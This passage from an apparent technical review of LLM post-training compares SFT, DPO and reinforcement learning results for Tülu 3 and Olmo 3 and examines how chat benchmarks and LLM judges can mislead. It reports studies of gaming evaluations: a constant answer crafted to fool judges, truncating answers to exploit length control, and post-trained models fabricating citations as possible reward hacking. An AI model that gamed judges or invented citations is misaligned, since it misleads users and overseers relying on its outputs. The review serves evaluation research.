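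Later in development, the team compared PPO and DPO more carefully, using one preference dataset to train both the DPO policy and PPO's reward model. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. PPO took 28 hours on two machines and DPO took four hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought more work might improve PPO's results. They chose DPO for preference training because it needed less compute, and kept PPO for the final stage.

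That stage used verifiable rewards on about 30,000 prompts, drawn from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and from instructions with checkable constraints like those in IFEval. A program gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Adding a reward model's score to this reward made the results noisier, so the team left it out.

| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
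|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

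DPO accounted for 4.1 of the 4.5 points that the 8B model's average score gained after SFT, and for all of the 70B model's gain. Verifiable rewards helped the 8B model mainly on the three benchmarks they targeted. Safety fell at both stages for both model sizes.

The effect of each stage on mathematics differed between the 8B and 405B models, so results from one size can't be assumed to hold at the other. At 405B, on a slightly different set of tests, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.3. At 8B, DPO added 10.5 points on MATH and reinforcement learning only 1.7.

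Meta's Instruct models started from the same pretrained models as Tülu 3, so they make a better comparison than most. Tülu 3 leads Llama 3.1 Instruct by 65.1 to 62.9 at 8B and by 76.2 to 74.1 at 70B. But AlpacaEval 2 and safety account for four-fifths of the lead at 8B, and without those two tests Meta's model is ahead at 70B by about 0.3 points. The result shows that an open recipe can match Meta's. It doesn't show that AI labels beat human ones, because the recipes also differ in their SFT data, judges and final stage, and the Allen Institute used these benchmarks to choose its recipe.

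Against a different pretrained model, the 8B version lost. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 66.5.

### Who or what judged the answers

By 2025, many developers were training reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They rarely used all three stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of the open reasoning models OpenThinker3 and s1 used only SFT, while Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Alibaba trained smaller Qwen 3 models by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

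Programs cannot check open-ended writing, so developers still need a judge for it. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Kimi K2 acted as its own critic, using written rubrics to compare pairs of its answers to open-ended prompts. Moonshot AI continued to train the critic during reinforcement learning, using tasks that a program could check, to keep its standards from drifting.

| Model | Who or what judged | Training after the first SFT | Not public |
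|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | People, through a reward model | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Preference data |
| Zephyr 7B | GPT-4 | DPO | Mistral's pretraining data |
| Tülu 2 | GPT-4 | DPO | Llama 2's pretraining data |
| Llama 3 | People, partly through a reward model | Rejection sampling and DPO, in rounds | Preference data |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o; programs | Length-normalised DPO, then PPO | Llama 3.1's pretraining data |
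| DeepSeek R1-Zero | Programs | Reinforcement learning, with no SFT | Training data |
| Kimi K2 | Programs; Kimi K2 itself | Reinforcement learning | Training data |
| Olmo 3 Think | Model size; programs; Qwen 3 32B | DPO, then a form of GRPO | – |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Model size; GPT-4.1; programs; Qwen 3 32B | Second SFT, DPO, then a form of GRPO | – |

What developers have released, shown in the last column, limits what outsiders can learn. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had public post-training data. Olmo 3 has public data and code, and the Allen Institute also released the model as it stood after each stage.

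### How the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in 7B and 32B sizes and has two main versions. Think writes out its reasoning, while Instruct answers directly. Both begin with the same SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples, mostly written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Instruct then has a second round of SFT on direct answers and tool use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, explains that the shared stage improved Instruct's mathematics and coding without making its answers longer. In one test at 7B, the shared stage raised Instruct's average score after SFT from 44.5 to 47.8.

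For Think's preference stage, the team used model size instead of a judge to decide which answer to prefer, as in Delta Learning. The chosen answer to each of 200,000 prompts came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. Instruct's set of about 260,000 pairs also includes some judged by GPT-4.1 and some multi-turn conversations. In the chat data, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens, to avoid training Instruct to give long-winded answers.

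The last stage covers mathematics, coding, following precise instructions and general chat. Programs check the answers for the first three. For chat, Qwen 3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. The stage is therefore partly RLAIF, even though the report calls it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The algorithm is a modified GRPO without the KL penalty. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward but doesn't divide the result by the standard deviation. With the division, a correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, and 1.0 if half the group is correct. Without it, the figures are 0.875 and 0.5, so problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves have less influence.

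Generating text takes most of the computation. Reinforcement learning for Think produced answers of more than 10,000 tokens on average, and the 32B run used about five times as much computing capacity to write answers as to update the model. Creating the synthetic training data also took a lot of computation, which *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts at about 4.9 million processor-hours on the Frontier supercomputer. Counts of the policy's own training steps don't include this work.

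### What each stage added to Olmo 3

Each score below is the average across the benchmarks that the Allen Institute used for that skill, except Chat, which is AlpacaEval 2 alone. The last column shows Olmo 3.1 Think, which the team released after extending the 32B reinforcement-learning run from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Think | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL | 32B longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
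| Mathematics | 64.9 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 77.1 |
| Reasoning | 73.1 | 74.5 | 78.2 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| Coding | 73.1 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Precise instructions | 54.0 | 52.1 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 68.3 | 81.0 |
| Knowledge | 47.2 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 58.0 | 59.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| Chat | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

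DPO improved most skills at both sizes but made Think slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than made up for this. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the reinforcement learning prompts used the same kinds of constraint as IFEval. But the 32B model also improved on IFBench, the other benchmark in the row, whose constraints were not in its training data. Its score there rose from 34.4 after DPO to 68.1 after the longer run.

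The chat score moved in the opposite direction at 32B. DPO raised it by 9.5 points, and the longer reinforcement-learning run erased that gain. Comparing only the SFT and final models would therefore suggest that the later stages had no effect on chat.

The Instruct models gained far more:

| Instruct | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 36.6 | 48.3 | 27.7 | 44.6 | 65.3 |
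| Reasoning | 42.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Coding | 48.8 | 49.2 | 55.6 | 59.2 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| Precise instructions | 54.6 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| Knowledge | 37.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| Chat | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Tool use | 53.7 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO added 13 to 17 points in mathematics for Instruct, compared with 2 to 3 points for Think. Both versions share a pretrained model and much of their preference data, so the gap probably comes mainly from the SFT models that DPO started from. Think's SFT model already reasoned at length and scored above 94 on MATH, which left DPO little to improve. Some of Instruct's gain may also come from longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues note that scores on MATH and on AIME, a demanding school competition, rise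 with answer length, and they filtered only the chat data for length.

In coding, reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the 7B Instruct model's gain, while DPO produced most of the 32B model's.

Chat scores on AlpacaEval 2 fell after reinforcement learning in both Instruct models, by 2.4 points at 7B and 9.9 at 32B. The test is one of the noisier ones in the set, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs, so only the 7B drop could be due to chance.

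The closest rival to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B among models of its size is Qwen 3 32B. Olmo scores higher on the 2025 AIME problems (78.1 to 70.9) and IFBench (68.1 to 37.3), but lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (83.3 to 90.2), and on logic puzzles (80.1 to 88.3). Olmo 3 was pretrained on about one-sixth as much data as Qwen 3, and their later training stages have almost nothing in common. Alibaba has not released the pretrained version of Qwen 3 32B, so nobody outside the company can measure what post-training added to it.

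### Why DPO still helped after SFT had stopped working

Since the chosen answers in Think's preference data came from a stronger model, imitation might have been enough. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a development version of the 7B model. The scores average ten benchmarks:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, source of the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, source of the rejected answers | 35.1 |
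| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| After more SFT, on the chosen answers only | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More SFT on answers from a model that scores 13 points higher made Olmo 3 worse on all ten benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were weaker than those Olmo 3 had already learned from in SFT. DPO on the same answers, paired with much worse ones, improved the average score. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that SFT on a strong model's answers made AI feedback almost redundant. With Olmo 3, preference pairs still helped after this kind of SFT had stopped helping.

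The Instruct experiments show how much depends on the contrast within each pair. The team first tried to modernise the older pipeline from OLMo 2 by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and by using newer models to write the answers:

| Preference data for a 7B development model | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answer models | 55.4 |
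| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, with no judge | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two kinds | 60.4 |

The better judge and better answers did not improve the results on their own. The newer models all wrote good answers, so the rejected ones were hardly worse than the chosen ones. Making the rejected answers worse raised the average by 2 points.

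Combining the two kinds of pair raised the average score by 2.8 points over the judge-free pairs alone. About 70% of that gain came from BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain across the other eight benchmarks was about 1 point.

### Which stage deserves the credit?

A table of scores after each stage seems to show what each method contributes. It really shows what the method added to one particular starting model. To separate the two, Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on the 7B Think model after SFT, without DPO. Each result comes from a single run:

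| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RL | SFT + DPO + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

On AIME 2025, either DPO or reinforcement learning alone provides most of the improvement. DPO adds 5.1 points and reinforcement learning then adds 1.5, but reinforcement learning without DPO adds 4.8, and removing DPO from the full pipeline lowers the score by only 1.8. Measuring the stages in order therefore attributes most of the gain to whichever comes first. DPO raises the average by 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points in the full pipeline, so the two methods mostly add different things there.

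Verifiable rewards make it hard to attribute a model's ability to its preference method. Before Tülu 3, an open model's mathematics score after DPO was usually its final score. Now a reinforcement-learning stage often follows and trains directly on mathematics problems. The finished model's AIME score then reflects both stages, so comparing it with the score of a model that had only DPO measures the effect of the extra stage as much as that of the preference method. The effect of preference training is also harder to isolate within the DPO stage, because DPO data now include mathematics and code from strong reasoning models and no longer record only which answers people like.

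A training stage can also raise benchmark scores without teaching the model anything new. If the benchmark questions were in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning may bring back memorised answers. Other researchers have found that some models improve in mathematics even when the rewards are random. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same test on Olmo 3's pretrained model, and its scores stayed flat or fell, so its gains from real rewards are unlikely to come from memorised answers.

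DPO can prepare a model for reinforcement learning in ways that the DPO model's own score doesn't show. After DPO, the 7B Think model's answers were less varied than after SFT, yet it solved more AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make those occasional successes more frequent. Tülu 3's developers had seen a related effect on GSM8K, where runs starting from the SFT and DPO models reached the same training reward, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. The stronger starting model usually did better on the test problems.

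The highest-scoring model at one stage is not always the best starting point for the next. Limiting answer length in Instruct's preference data lowered its scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. At 7B, reinforcement learning capped answers at 8,000 tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues suspect that a concise model could make better use of that space. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about the project, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe the same problem one stage earlier, when an SFT model that scored lower than another ended up much better after DPO.

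Developers also order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, lists SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning for OLMo 2, and SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, then a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5 8B. DPO therefore started from an SFT model in OLMo 2 but from a model already trained with reinforcement learning in Apertus, so its gains in the two families aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark.

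### Changes that the averages miss

Post-training also makes a model's answers more alike, and the released Olmo 3 checkpoints make it possible to see when this happens. In a second study from the group that compared methods under domain shift, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had the 7B models write 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. They again compared the answers' embeddings, ignoring the reasoning that Think writes before its answer. The figures give the variety left after each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's:

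| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 100 | 100 |
| Shared reasoning SFT | 38 | 38 |
| Instruct's second SFT | – | 62 |
| DPO | 34 | 39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 38 | 34 |

The largest fall in variety comes from SFT on reasoning, before any preference method is applied. Instruct's second SFT restores some of the lost variety, and DPO then removes most of that gain. DPO reduces Instruct's remaining variety by 37%, but Think's by only about 11%. Both versions end up with nearly the same amount of variety.

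Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data, more than the method, determines where variety disappears. Nearly all of the shared SFT data came from two teacher models, while Instruct's second SFT drew on more sources. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment changed only the number of teachers. Think and Instruct also differ in what their data train them to do, and Instruct had one more stage. The finding explains why DPO's effects can look so different between studies. In the group's earlier experiment with Llama models, DPO nearly halved the diversity of summaries after a narrow SFT stage, a much larger drop than in Think.

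Losing variety is sometimes an improvement, because many of the answers that disappear are wrong. Among correct answers alone, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval's coding problems, but 57–64% remained in mathematics and 83% on IFEval. The narrowing also makes it less useful to sample several answers and take a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, although Think was already right 93% of the time with one answer.

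The Olmo 3 team also released RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the original variety on average but solved only 50–61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety, and it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18 points.

Some harmful changes don't show up in the usual tables. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models 900 questions about law, medicine and other sciences, using checkpoints from before and after post-training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple preference model that saw only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed, favoured the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A judge that doesn't look up references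 could reward fabricated citations in the same way during training. However, the study did not change any model's rewards, and Naboulsi accepts that ordinary instruction-following could also explain the rise, since post-trained models are better at supplying citations when asked.

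## What do the benchmark scores measure?

Most comparisons of DPO and its variants use two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both measure how often OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo picks the trained model's answer over a reference answer, which comes from GPT-4 Turbo itself in AlpacaEval 2 and from an older GPT-4 in Arena-Hard. These win rates rank models in roughly the same order as human voters do. But GPT-4 Turbo's choices depend more on style than on factual errors, and it can favour models trained on text it generated. Tests that a program can mark avoid these biases, but they cover only part of what people use a chat model for.

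### From answers to scores

| Benchmark | Prompts | Who or what judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations | GPT-4, one answer at a time | Average mark from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo, comparing with GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo, comparing with an older GPT-4's answer | Win rate |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors ask | The visitor, comparing two anonymous models | Rating |
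| GSM8K | 1,319 | A program that compares the final number with the solution | Share correct |
| IFEval | About 500 | A program that tests each constraint | Share of constraints met |

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge sees the trained model's answer and the baseline's in random order and gives a probability that the trained model's is better. The average over all prompts is the win rate, so a model that matches the baseline scores 50%. Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the question, then reasons about the two answers and compares them on a five-point scale, as Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues explain in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). It compares each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgements per model.

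Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes. On its scale, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 20-point lead means 53%. Arena can also add terms to the formula for features such as length and formatting, a method it calls style control.

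GSM8K and IFEval need no judge, but their scores still depend on the marking program's rules. Li's 3B scores, for example, depended mostly on how strictly the program matched the answer's format. Scores on small tests are also noisy. Lanchantin and colleagues had their models answer every mathematics problem 50 times, and the standard error was still about 5 points on AMC23, a short set of competition problems. Online DPO's 4-point lead over offline DPO on that test is therefore weak evidence by itself that online DPO is better.

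### How length control works

Judge models and people both tend to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins on prompt x) = σ(a + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + d)

The term a is the overall difference between the model and the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers to the prompt, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length. The function tanh flattens out, so extra length matters less and less. The term d allows for prompts that suit the baseline unusually well or badly. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted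 probabilities over all prompts.

Suppose a is −0.5, φ is 1.2 and d is zero. On a prompt where the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 1.2 × 0.76 = 0.91, and the model's chance of winning is σ(0.41), or 60%. Without the length term, the chance is σ(−0.5), or 38%, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answer is longer.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

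The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones with preference training. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained with DPO fell eight places, while a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose twenty. Raw win rates are therefore especially misleading for comparing preference methods, because some of these methods make answers much longer, as offline DPO did in Apertus 1.5.

AlpacaEval 2 corrects only for length, so other biases remain, such as the judge's preference for lists or for its own text. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression could include terms for these too. The correction also treats all of the judge's preference for length as bias. If a longer answer wins because it explains something the shorter one leaves out, it loses some of the credit it deserves.

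Developers can also exploit the correction by shortening answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only its best ones at full length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. A safeguard that limits φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

### What judge models reward

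In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant text in reply to every prompt. They had written the text to mislead the judge:

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

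Length control raised the constant answer's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by almost 10 points, from a raw 76.9%, because the answer was short. However, answers that simply asked for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons, so a model is unlikely to get such scores by accident. The experiment shows that these benchmarks can't protect a leaderboard from cheats, but it is much weaker evidence about the scores of honestly trained models.

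Feuer and colleagues studied biases that affect honest models too. They took the Arena-Hard answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO, altered all of them in one way, and had the judge score them again:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

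Sarcasm changes more of an answer than one false statement does, because it affects every sentence. But a user who relies on the answer would probably mind the false statement more.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judge models to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately. Across the models under test, the style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. The altered answers are better evidence that style caused the verdict, because a correlation this close to 1 suggests that the judges may have repeated their overall verdict when asked about style.

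The same study measured what DPO on UltraFeedback added to three SFT models. It compared Arena-Hard with a collection of 19 tests that have known answers:

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

None of the changes in instruction-following is larger than the margin of error. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not track concrete measures of quality. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that a 23-point rise on Arena-Hard is not a sign that the model knows more. DPO may well have made answers clearer or more pleasant to read, which tests with known answers do not measure.

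The size of a gain also depends on the judge. Online DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Lanchantin and colleagues' model from 27.3 to 83.1 (56 points) when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but from 32.0 to 62.8 (31 points) when GPT-4o was. The two judges ranked the training methods in nearly the same order, so rankings depend less on the judge than scores do.

### Human votes and private testing

Chatbot Arena replaces the judge model with people, but developers can choose which of their models receive a public score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on the site before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

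Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the models are identical. If a developer submits 27 copies of one model and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

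*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the advantage in its simulations: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects in its published reply that these figures depend on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also notes that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

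Arena is right that new votes remove the luck in the winning score, but a developer with many versions can still find the one that suits Arena's voters best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best model. A version that voters like is not necessarily better at other things, though, and a university group that submits one model can't choose among versions. Selection matters even more when the tested version is not the one people can download. Willison (2025), who writes about language models, quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

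Developers can also train on Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in an SFT mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replies that Arena-Hard uses a judge model instead of human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much such training would raise an Arena rating.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions privately and withdraw them. Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

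### When the labeller and the judge are related

If GPT-4 supplies the training data and also judges the result, the trained model may score well because it has picked up GPT-4's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

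Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, so the leakage score is 20%.

| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
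| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased, because the score would also be near zero if they had similar preferences and both favoured the same student. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

The bias seems to come mainly from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which student had written an answer. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

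The leakage score depended heavily on the training method. SFT on a large model's answers gave a score of 23.6%. For DPO, Li and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on human-written answers and used the large models only to choose between pairs of answers. This gave a score of 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47% in the example above. Training on a large model's answers evidently passes on its habits much more strongly than training on its choices does.

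These results suggest that benchmarks judged by GPT-4 favour models trained on AI feedback over those trained on human feedback. Training on GPT-4's judgements, as in UltraFeedback, makes a model more likely to write what GPT-4 prefers, and MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score answers by GPT-4's preferences. A model trained on human choices learns its annotators' preferences instead, and loses points wherever these differ from GPT-4's, even if most users would agree with the annotators.

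Li and colleagues did not train a model on human feedback, so their results do not measure the size of the advantage. It may be only a few points when only the labels come from the judge, and is probably larger when the SFT answers also come from the judge or a closely related model. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming.

Asking the judge to be fairer is unlikely to solve the problem. On pairs with human labels, changing the prompt left GPT-4's bias towards its students about the same (17.8 before, 18.3 after), while adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3.

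### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Reward models are judges as well, and developers often choose them by their benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model scores the one good answer out of four highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations. The categories are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the question, and Ties. A Ties prompt, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several right answers, and the reward model should score all of them above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

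Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers by Tülu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The team then trained the same SFT model with PPO, using 17 of its own reward models. These are some of the results:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
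| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| From Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| From Tülu 3 8B SFT, trained on different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| From Tülu 3 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| From Tülu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| From Tülu 3 8B SFT, deliberately poor | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers, but PPO with it raised the policy's average score by only 0.4 points from 54.1. Nine reward models came from the Tülu 3 family and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Accuracy was clearly linked to results only among the deliberately poor reward models.

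This helps to explain why Google's researchers and Ivison and colleagues found that better reward models didn't reliably produce better policies. It also affects comparisons between PPO and DPO. Tülu 3's DPO model, trained on the same preference data, scored 60.3. A researcher would conclude that DPO was far better than PPO after using the top-scoring reward model, but would find them about equal after using one from the policy's own family. Sharing a pretrained model is not enough to avoid this problem, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share one.

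*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy generates three answers that should rank third, second and first. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which swaps the best two. The first model is perfectly accurate, but the variance of its scores is about 1,900 times smaller, so it gives the policy almost no signal about what to change.

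Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In the example, the bound is about 12 times higher for the accurate reward model, other things being equal. The variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so a reward model can suit one policy but not another. This might explain part of the family effect in Malik and colleagues' results.

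High scores can also stop being informative once developers compete for them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench had become associated with worse results after RLHF.

### Which benchmarks still separate models in 2026

A benchmark is saturated when most of the models under comparison score near the maximum. GSM8K is saturated for large open models. Tülu 3 70B already scored above 90% after SFT in 2024. But the test still separates small models, as Li's results at 1.5 billion parameters showed. MATH is nearly saturated for reasoning models, since Olmo 3 Think scored above 94 after SFT alone. On MT-Bench, the best model was only about a point below the maximum by late 2024.

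Newer reports have moved towards harder tests with checkable answers, such as AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and IFBench in Olmo 3. In the Apertus 1.5 report of October 2026, Xu and colleagues also evaluate tool use, long documents, translation and knowledge of different cultures. They found that switching on written reasoning raised the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points, so two models have to be compared in the same mode.

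AlpacaEval is still used, including in the Apertus report, and Yuan and colleagues used both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in 2026. But the baseline answers in AlpacaEval 2 come from a 2023 model, and high win rates against that model have become hard to interpret. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO model beat GPT-4 Turbo 83% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, although the chat training had made the DPO model worse at mathematics.

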